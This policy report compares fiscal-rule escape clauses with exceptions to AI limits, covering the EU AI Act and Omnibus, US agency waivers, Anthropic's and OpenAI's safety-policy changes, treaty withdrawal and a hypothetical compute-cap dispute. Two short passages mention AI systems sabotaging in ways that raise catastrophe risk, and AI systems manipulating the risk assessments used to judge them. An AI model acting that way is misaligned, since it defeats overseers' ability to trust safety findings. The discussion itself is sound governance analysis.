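The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including real-time remote biometric identification by the police in public places, for instance with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) notes that the ban has exceptions, including searching for kidnapping victims and preventing a terrorist attack.

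Even then, the police normally need prior permission for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases, Article 5(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, lets them start without permission if they ask for it within 24 hours. According to the European Commission's web page *Recital 35*, part of the Act's preamble, they must also keep such use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not ask earlier. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

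This procedure is fast and includes an independent check, which the activation of March 2020 lacked. The duty to delete the data removes much of the benefit of a false claim, as Halac and Yared's model requires. Some benefit remains, because an officer who has already found a suspect will remember where that person was. The 24-hour limit applies only to the request, so a slow court could leave the cameras running for longer.

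A judge can rule on such cases quickly because the question is narrow. Evidence that a kidnapping is in progress is much easier to assess than the state of the European economy.

The ban is also narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only to systems that identify people remotely and in real time, in publicly accessible places, for law enforcement. Police who run similar software on recordings a week later need no emergency exception from this ban, although other rules still apply.

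### High-risk systems that have not passed their checks

The AI Act permits many other sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, but classes them as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, allow a particular system onto the market before the assessment is finished.

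Recital 130 of the EU AI Act lists the acceptable reasons for allowing an AI system to be used before its assessment is complete: public security, people's lives and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructural assets. For example, if hospitals needed software to rank emergency patients during an epidemic and the assessment would take months, the regulator could let them use it in the meantime.

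Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national regulator permit the use of a system before its assessment is complete. The permission is temporary and covers one country, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. The regulator can grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object, and the regulator must withdraw the permission if the Commission finds it unjustified. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before requesting permission, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for that request, such as the 24 hours it sets for live facial recognition.

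Article 46 is much more limited than the general escape clause, because it mainly lets a provider finish proving its compliance later.

### The 2026 Omnibus

Article 46 has had little practical effect so far because the duty to pass the assessment does not yet apply. For uses such as hiring, the duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 and was published in the EU's Official Journal nine days before the original date. It also moved the start for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

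The legislators cited delays in finishing technical standards and appointing national regulators, and the resulting rise in costs. The European Commission had given much the same reasons in its proposal. These problems are serious because a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard or get a certificate from a body that has not been appointed.

Member states were partly to blame for the delay, since they were responsible for setting up the national regulators. Colombia's fiscal council had objected when the government cited a problem it had created itself. The Omnibus did not have to pass that kind of test, because legislators may change a law for any reason that wins enough votes.

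Amending the law had advantages over the March 2020 activation of the escape clause. The European Parliament had to agree, the negotiations took months, and the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start automatically unless legislators vote for another delay. The legislators also wrote that they wanted to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection", but during the sixteen months of the first postponement people will have less protection than they would have had under the original law.

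The AI Act has a grace period, which the Omnibus clarified. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change. The postponement therefore gives companies sixteen more months to release systems that may stay exempt for years.

### Waivers in the US government

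The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's executive office, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. In April 2025, it replaced the Biden administration's rules with a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB wanted agencies to use more AI, but it kept minimum practices for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

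The minimum practices include testing the system before use, monitoring it afterwards, training its operators and letting people appeal against its decisions. Agencies must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. They had a year to comply, after which they had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements.

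OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive one or more of these practices for a specific system. The officer must find, in writing and from a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that one of two conditions holds:

- Following the requirement would increase the overall risks to safety or rights.
- It would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first condition covers cases in which a safeguard would do more harm than good. For example, people could die if an agency had to switch off a flood-warning system until it finished the paperwork. The second condition is looser because the agency itself decides which operations are critical and how much of an impediment is unacceptable.

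The officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if circumstances change significantly. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must send OMB its scope, justification and supporting evidence.

Agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). An agency that keeps a system off its public list must still publish how many such systems have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each. These records are much better than those the Commission published in March 2020.

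The review is weaker than the record-keeping. OMB receives the reports, but the officer does not need its approval. The officer who granted the waiver also certifies it each year, and that officer's job includes promoting the use of AI in the agency. The officer therefore has little reason to find that last year's waiver was a mistake. There is also no limit on the number of renewals.

Some systems don't need a waiver. OMB exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and left national security systems out of the memorandum. Pilot projects are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them.

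### Reclassifying systems instead of waiving the rules

Agencies have hardly used the waivers. FedScoop, a news site about US government technology, contacted 28 agencies around the April 2026 risk management deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the waived requirement appears not to have applied in the first place.

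Agencies could more easily avoid the minimum practices by reclassifying a system, since none of the practices apply if the agency decides that the system is not high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at another laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses, but moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

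Many of these decisions may be correct. An office assistant that summarises documents is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the rule is meant to get agencies to retire systems that fail their checks. The Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, but FedScoop cautioned that the published information did not show whether the department had misclassified any.

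Outsiders have difficulty checking a determination that an AI use is not high-impact. An official who disagrees with OMB's presumption that a use is high-impact, which covers uses such as those on a list in the memorandum, must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The agency should publish a summary, but OMB sees the full determination only if it asks, whereas it automatically receives the evidence for every waiver. An official who doubts that a system could pass the checks therefore has a reason to argue that its use is not high-impact before seeking a waiver.

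In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, encouraged agencies to use more AI in hiring. It advised that tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers access to employment only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Whether a hiring tool is high-impact therefore depends largely on how heavily recruiters rely on its assessment, and applicants cannot see this reliance.

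The number of waivers is a poor measure of how often agencies set the practices aside. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but several large departments had not published updated lists when the article appeared in April. Ireland's fiscal council faced a similar problem with spending labelled as temporary.

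Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. An increase might be a good sign if it came from officials seeking waivers for systems they would otherwise have reclassified.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The exceptions in the AI Act and the OMB memorandum mostly concern selling or using AI. Some companies also have policies on whether to continue developing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks, so it is not a binding AI limit. But it shows how one developer thinks about the conditions for stopping development.

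Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. The May 2025 version also stated that if a model needed stricter safeguards that Anthropic could not introduce immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were in place.

Anthropic dropped the general pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

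Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The case for considering competitors is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones continue and take the lead.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A condition based on a company's lead would not make anyone stop in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If three companies are a few weeks apart, none has a significant lead, so none would have to stop, even if all three lacked adequate safeguards.

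The condition is also hard to verify, because Anthropic has to judge its own lead without full knowledge of what its rivals have built but not released. The new policy provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, who could play a role like a fiscal council's, but Anthropic can still change the policy. It keeps a public list of the versions and had issued four more by July 2026. Like the EU's legislators, the company relaxed its rule by rewriting it rather than declaring an emergency.

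### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has had something closer to an escape clause since April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It has promised that it would then rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

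The reasoning is that once one company makes a dangerous capability available, a second company prevents less harm by withholding it. The conditions are in some respects more demanding than those the EU's finance ministers stated in March 2020. Outsiders can often observe the triggering event, and the limit on overall risk resembles the sustainability condition, which the ministers left out. But OpenAI itself decides whether each condition is met. The terms set no end date, and OpenAI did not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improved its own.

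Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The danger is that the least careful company sets the standard for the others. Keeping safeguards stronger than a rival's limits the decline only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could then lower its own figure to 60% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk could rule out that reduction, and OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

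A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because of how it treats the level of assurance required of safeguards. That would be a problem for the clause on rivals too, because outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has departed from a vague requirement. Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI plans to deal with unforeseen dangers by revising the framework once they become known. By contrast, OpenAI has already set out how it might relax its safeguards in response to a rival.

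The clause cannot release OpenAI from its legal obligations, including those under the AI Act, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers separately. When OpenAI published that document, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can relax those extra practices, but it cannot use a competitor's carelessness as a defence against a regulator.

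### Suspending or leaving a treaty

Supporters of a halt to AI development have published draft treaties that would cap or stop the training of powerful models, but no such treaty is in force. If one took effect without its own terms for suspension or withdrawal, the general law of treaties would apply. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can suspend a treaty if they all consent. A single country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A country that can withdraw on either ground must give at least 12 months' notice.

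Arms-control treaties often make it easier to leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it judges the emergency itself. North Korea invoked this right when it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

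### Which exceptions have been used

The urgency exception for live facial recognition has the strongest independent check, but no use of it is publicly known. The EU's ban has applied only since February 2025, and police forces have reasons not to publicise such operations. The Omnibus and Anthropic's new policy, the two changes with the clearest effects, both amended the rules.

| Provision | Who decides | Test | How long | What follows | Used? |
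|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: urgent live facial recognition | police first, then a court or independent authority | justified urgency and a permitted purpose | police must request permission within 24 hours | if refused, police stop and delete the data | no known case |
| AI Act, Article 46: use before assessment | national regulator; the Commission can overrule it | exceptional reasons, such as public security or health | limited period | provider completes the assessment | no known case; main duties not yet in force |
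| 2026 Omnibus | European Parliament and Council | none; legislators cited late standards and regulators | until December 2027 or August 2028 | duties start automatically, with a grace period for older models | yes |
| US federal waivers | agency's chief AI officer | more risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | no limit, but yearly certification | report to OMB and public summary | very rarely |
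| Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic | whether it has a significant lead over competitors | no fixed period | risk reports with provision for external review | pledge changed in February 2026; no known decision under the new condition |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | OpenAI | rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | no fixed period | public acknowledgement; safeguards stay above the rival's | no known adjustment |

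## Would the fiscal clause work as a model for suspending AI limits?

The EU's clause would be a poor model for AI limits if negotiators copied it whole, but parts of it are worth borrowing. A formal decision, a ceiling on the size of the departure and an expiry date would all suit an agreement that caps training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The trigger would suit it badly, because a government that wants to exceed the cap will probably point to a rival's secret project, which no statistical office measures. Precedents in the literature on AI agreements come mainly from arms control and environmental treaties, so the comparison with budget rules is this report's own.

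### The case for a limit that can bend

The usual argument for escape clauses in budget rules is that a government that can depart from a limit openly and for a set time has less reason to cheat, leave the agreement or get the limit repealed. The same argument applies to AI limits.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes a similar argument about a treaty that caps training compute. Finke assumes the parties cannot switch off one another's data centres, so reputation is the main reason to comply. Governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and a government with no legal way to act on a new assessment is more likely to break the treaty.

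Finke's solution is a right to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. An escape clause would be milder. It would let a government exceed the cap once, for a stated purpose, but the government would still have to admit inspectors and later return to the cap, which it would not have to do if it withdrew.

Some supporters of a pause also worry about how long it would last. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the pause is temporary because a permanent one would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the race might then resume in worse circumstances. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the breakdown of such a deal as a bigger danger than secret projects. No such treaty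 exists to test these judgements, but if breakdown is the bigger danger, it is worth giving up some strictness to keep an aggrieved government inside the agreement.

Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old pledge to pause had an "escape clause" in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version made the clause much easier to use by extending it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's risk thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic still dropped the pledge altogether in 2026.

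### The case against

A government that has borrowed too much can raise taxes or cut spending later. This does not always reverse the damage, since a debt crisis can impoverish a country for years, but the debt is visible and lenders often give some warning. Building a dangerous AI model is harder to reverse. Its owner can delete it, but thieves may already have copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the researchers will remember how they built it. Anthropic wants developers to show that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. If a model carried out such sabotage during a suspension, reinstating the limit would not undo it.

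An AI exemption could also remove the limit when it matters most. A compute cap is partly meant to stop rivals from racing each other, and it cannot do that if fear of a race is enough to suspend it. Each government that uses the exemption also gives the others a reason to follow, whereas a government that spends more in a recession usually helps its neighbours, because some of the money buys their exports.

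The party that asks for relief from an AI limit also stands to gain a great deal. Finance ministers would like to borrow more too, but a few extra points of deficit do not give a country a lasting advantage over its neighbours, whereas a more capable AI model might give its developer a lasting advantage over competitors. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic had relied on its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that was untrue.

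### The naval treaty of 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a clause for this kind of rivalry. Britain, the United States and France had limited their battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan was not a party. Under Article 25, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, a party could depart from the limits if an outsider built a ship that exceeded them and the party considered the departure necessary for its own security. It had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The parties then consulted to keep the departure as small as possible, and the party could go ahead after three months.

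In early 1938, the three governments discussed using the clause. According to a telegram from Johnson, the US chargé d'affaires in London, Britain was willing to accept Japan's assurances that it was not building oversized ships and did not intend to, together with figures for its maximum tonnages and gun calibres. The French representative said that his government had been unable to confirm that Japan was building such ships. The British thought it was probably best to invoke the clause at once and hold any talks during the three-month wait.

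Britain invoked the clause because of reports and Japan's refusal to give assurances, according to a newspaper account in the National Library of New Zealand's collection. The suspicion was correct, as Japan had begun work in 1937 on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

The clause preserved a limit, though a looser one. By June the parties had settled on 45,000 tons. The British government told parliament that this was higher than it had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. But the treaty let the parties exceed the old limit for as long as it remained in force, and set no date for returning to 35,000 tons. Japanese naval circles, quoted in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did. This was partly an excuse, since Japan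 was already building them, but an honest rival could have said the same. War broke out in Europe the next year, so nobody knows how long the new limit would have held.

This treaty is closer to the AI problem than the EU's budget rules are, and its procedure for stating and reducing a departure from its terms is better than anything the finance ministers agreed in March 2020. Its weakness is that it did not require anyone independent to establish whether Japan was building the ships.

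### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The Commission acted on a forecast in 2020, but anyone could later check that forecast against published GDP figures. An AI agreement could not rely on a trigger that outsiders can check in this way, because developers, intelligence agencies or the accused government would hold most of the evidence.

Inspectors could produce some of the missing data. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A includes an estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that monitoring is practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may learn to combine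 many small clusters for one large training run. Inspectors could then miss such a run if they exempt small sites.

A chip count is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Finke describes a safety test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. The first testers were honest but had too little time. Anthropic adds that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate the results. A finding that a model is safe therefore deserves less trust than an official estimate of GDP.

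### A shared emergency or a claim about a rival

The general escape clause requires a downturn across the euro area or the EU as a whole. Some AI emergencies might be similarly widespread. If a new pandemic broke out and scientists needed a model above the cap to design a vaccine, every country would face the same threat, and one shared training run could serve them all. The general clause would be a reasonable starting point for such a case.

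The fiscal clause would not work as a model for a government that accuses a rival of breaking the limits. The finance ministers reached consensus in 2020 partly because no government had caused the pandemic. An accusation needs a finding about one country's conduct, and that country must have a chance to answer. In arms control, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, alleging without such a finding that the United States was not complying. According to Finke, the treaty has since expired.

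It also matters whether the rival belongs to the agreement. The naval clause applied only to ships built by or for outsiders, and Finke recommends a withdrawal right mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If a member breaks the cap, the others can first try to make it stop. Under Article IV of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, a member that discovers a training run above the limit must report it, and the treaty's international authority shares evidence of a violation with all parties. Reporting a violation is a better first step than allowing other members to copy it.

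### A safeguard that no suspension removes

The sustainability condition is worth copying only in a much stronger form. In 2020 the Commission and the ministers never assessed whether it was met. The 2024 regulation is somewhat better. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 27 requires the Commission to give the Council and the European Parliament an analysis establishing that activating the clause will not endanger sustainability. But the regulation still sets no test that the analysis must pass.

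An AI agreement would need a minimum set of safeguards that inspectors can check before training begins. These might include protection of the weights against theft, an independent safety assessment and a way for inspectors to halt the run. Anthropic's policy partly sets such a minimum by separating protections the company plans to keep whatever its rivals do from recommendations it cannot follow alone. Williams and Freund consider the unconditional protections relatively modest.

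Some proposals would keep obligations in force even after a country leaves a treaty. Under *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It, a government that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and help the authority certify that the country will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. Ford describes similar ideas for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a joint paper, the US and South Korea urged the UN Security Council to keep inspections going in any country that withdraws, and Germany wanted such a country to use the nuclear material it had obtained as a member only for peaceful purposes.

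The certification rule is too demanding, because a government that leaves out of fear of a rival's AI is unlikely to help prove that it cannot build its own. A safeguard that governs how a country trains a model, but does not ban training it, is more likely to survive a crisis.

### Limits on size

The Commission's cap of 1.5% of GDP on extra defence spending is the part of the fiscal model that transfers most easily to AI limits. Engineers can state the size of a training run in operations (FLOP), and inspectors can compare that number with a data centre's capacity. A permission could specify one run, one site and one purpose.

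The difficulty is choosing where to cap computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four set a strict cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the highest allows a thousand times as much computation as the lowest. The other four focus on verification and leave the cap open.

Exceeding a compute limit also differs from overspending because a slightly larger training run might give a model a dangerous new ability, whereas another 0.1% of GDP in borrowing usually does about as much harm as the 0.1% before it. Even a fixed compute cap becomes looser over time. As Finke notes, developers will keep finding better training data and algorithms, so the same compute will produce more capable models. Governments could therefore negotiate a permission that seems small but allows much more capable models a few years later.

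### Time limits measured in weeks

Automatic expiry suits AI as well as budgets, but a year is too long. Governments plan budgets by the year, while a developer with enough chips can finish a large training run in weeks, so permission to exceed the limits should end with the run. Otherwise, the first yearly review might come long after the model exists.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how time affects an AI pause between two rival countries. In its example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader much less time to respond to cheating.

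Shorter response times require more monitoring to deter a secret advance. In Gan's example, that monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once the follower can catch up in less than about 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile for 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about what each country wants. But wherever chips keep accumulating, reviews at fixed yearly intervals will become too slow.

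Finke's plan would put an expiry date on the limit itself, ending the agreement after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the cap, and the parties could agree on two more years if they had not settled the conditions. The cap would therefore end if the parties did nothing, whereas the EU's budget rules return if finance ministers do nothing. A temporary cap may attract more signatures, but Finke acknowledges that developers could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training. Developers could likewise collect chips and data before an expected suspension.

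### An independent opinion before the first decision

The European Fiscal Board gives an opinion on extending the general escape clause but not on activating it. For AI, the initial decision to suspend the limits may be the only one that matters, so an independent evaluator has to report before that decision is made.

Several authors already want evaluators to have real power, mostly to start a limit or to decide when it can safely end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which the Existential Risk Observatory introduces in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, proposes a pause that begins when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website lets an international authority halt a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their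 systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Finke also considers making relaxation of the cap depend on a council of experts, but thinks governments may refuse to join if they disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be. Finke therefore has the new organisation propose conditions and lets the parties decide whether to accept them.

The evaluator could have different powers over different questions. Governments could reject its finding on whether a rival has cheated if they publicly explained why, but they could not override a finding that the proposed run fails the minimum safeguard. Making that second finding binding goes further than the EU's duty to comply or explain. It also matters who chooses the evaluator. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has had to approve the outside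 reviewers the company selects. In a treaty, neither the accuser nor the accused should choose the evaluator.

### Returning to the limit

A duty to restore compliance works only partly for AI. The cap can apply again the day after a permission ends, but the model trained under that permission will still exist. Making its owner use less compute the following year would be like repaying a debt, but it would not remove the model's capabilities. The treaty could instead require the owner to keep the model under inspection and restrict its use.

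Safety research could partly make up for the use of an exemption. In Gan's example, when both countries do matched, verified safety research, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 25.5, almost seven months longer than without it. The rules could require a country that had used an exemption to do a set amount of such research for the others and publish it in full. That would be more useful than a promise to train less later, although no amount of research guarantees that a particular model is safe.

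### An invented case: a rival accused of breaking the cap

Suppose 12 countries agree not to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Country A then claims that Country B, another member, has secretly trained one with 5 × 10^25, and asks permission to do the same. A has satellite images of an undeclared data centre that uses a lot of power, and an informant it will not name. B replies that the site only runs finished models for customers, which the agreement allows.

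A owns 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second, so the run would take about two weeks. In a year they could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than 100 times the cap.

The table applies three procedures to A's request. The first follows the general clause as ministers used it in 2020, the second follows the national clause of 2024, and the third adds the changes discussed above.

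| | 2020 procedure | 2024 procedure | Amended procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | all members, by consensus | members vote on the secretariat's recommendation | members except A and B vote |
| Evidence | secretariat's expectation | secretariat's analysis | inspection of B's site and an independent opinion |
| Who may exceed the cap | everyone | A | A, if B refuses to stop |
| Size | no limit | no limit in the rules, though members could add one | one run of at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
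| Safeguard | nobody assesses it | secretariat's analysis, with no set test | evaluator can block the run |
| End | when members decide | date chosen by members | end of the run, or 90 days |

Under the 2020 procedure, B could block the request whether or not it had cheated. If B had cheated, it might prefer to agree, since the suspension would cover all 12 countries and make any further run of its own legal. Consensus would therefore not show whether A's claim was true. If the members did agree, nothing would stop A from continuing after its first run.

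The 2024 procedure takes away B's veto and gives the members an analysis. But the secretariat would have to rely largely on A's evidence, and no independent body would review the analysis. Suppose the members approve the request and B is innocent. A finishes its model two weeks later, before anyone has established whether its accusation was true. B can then make its own request with far better evidence than A had, because A's large model exists, and the false accusation would have started a race between them.

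The amended procedure would work as follows:

1. A gives its evidence to international inspectors in confidence and states the size, site and purpose of its planned run. The cap stays in force.
2. Inspectors visit B's data centre within ten days and check its chips, power records and computer logs.
3. Within six weeks of the request, the evaluator publishes its opinion on whether B broke the cap and whether A's run would meet the minimum safeguard.
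4. If B has cheated, the members order it to stop and put the model under inspection. They vote on A's request only if B refuses.
5. If A gets permission, inspectors monitor the run. The cap then applies again, and A owes the others safety research.

If B is innocent and lets the inspectors in, A's request fails and nobody trains a larger model. If B has cheated but complies with the order, there is one oversized model instead of two. A gets its exemption only if B defies the other members. The hardest case is an innocent B that turns the inspectors away to protect military secrets. Its refusal would look like guilt, as Japan's did in 1938, and A might get permission on a false claim. Members would need to agree beforehand on inspections that reveal how a site uses its chips without exposing everything else there.

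The evaluator could still be wrong. If wrongly granting the request would do ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, members should grant it only if they are at least 91% sure that the claim is true. If they start out 50% sure, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time can raise their confidence only to 90%, just below that threshold. In the 2020 recession, wrongly refusing to suspend the fiscal rules would have done more harm than wrongly suspending them. A government that believes B's model could provide a decisive military advantage would dispute the ten-to-one ratio, and no inspection can settle that disagreement.

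A might not wait, either. Six weeks is about 12% of the 12 months that Gan's follower needs to catch up at the start of a pause, but 24% of the 5.7 months it needs two years later. A can also start its run at any time, because the agreement leaves it in control of its own chips. A is more likely to wait if inspectors have been visiting B's data centres all along and can answer within days.
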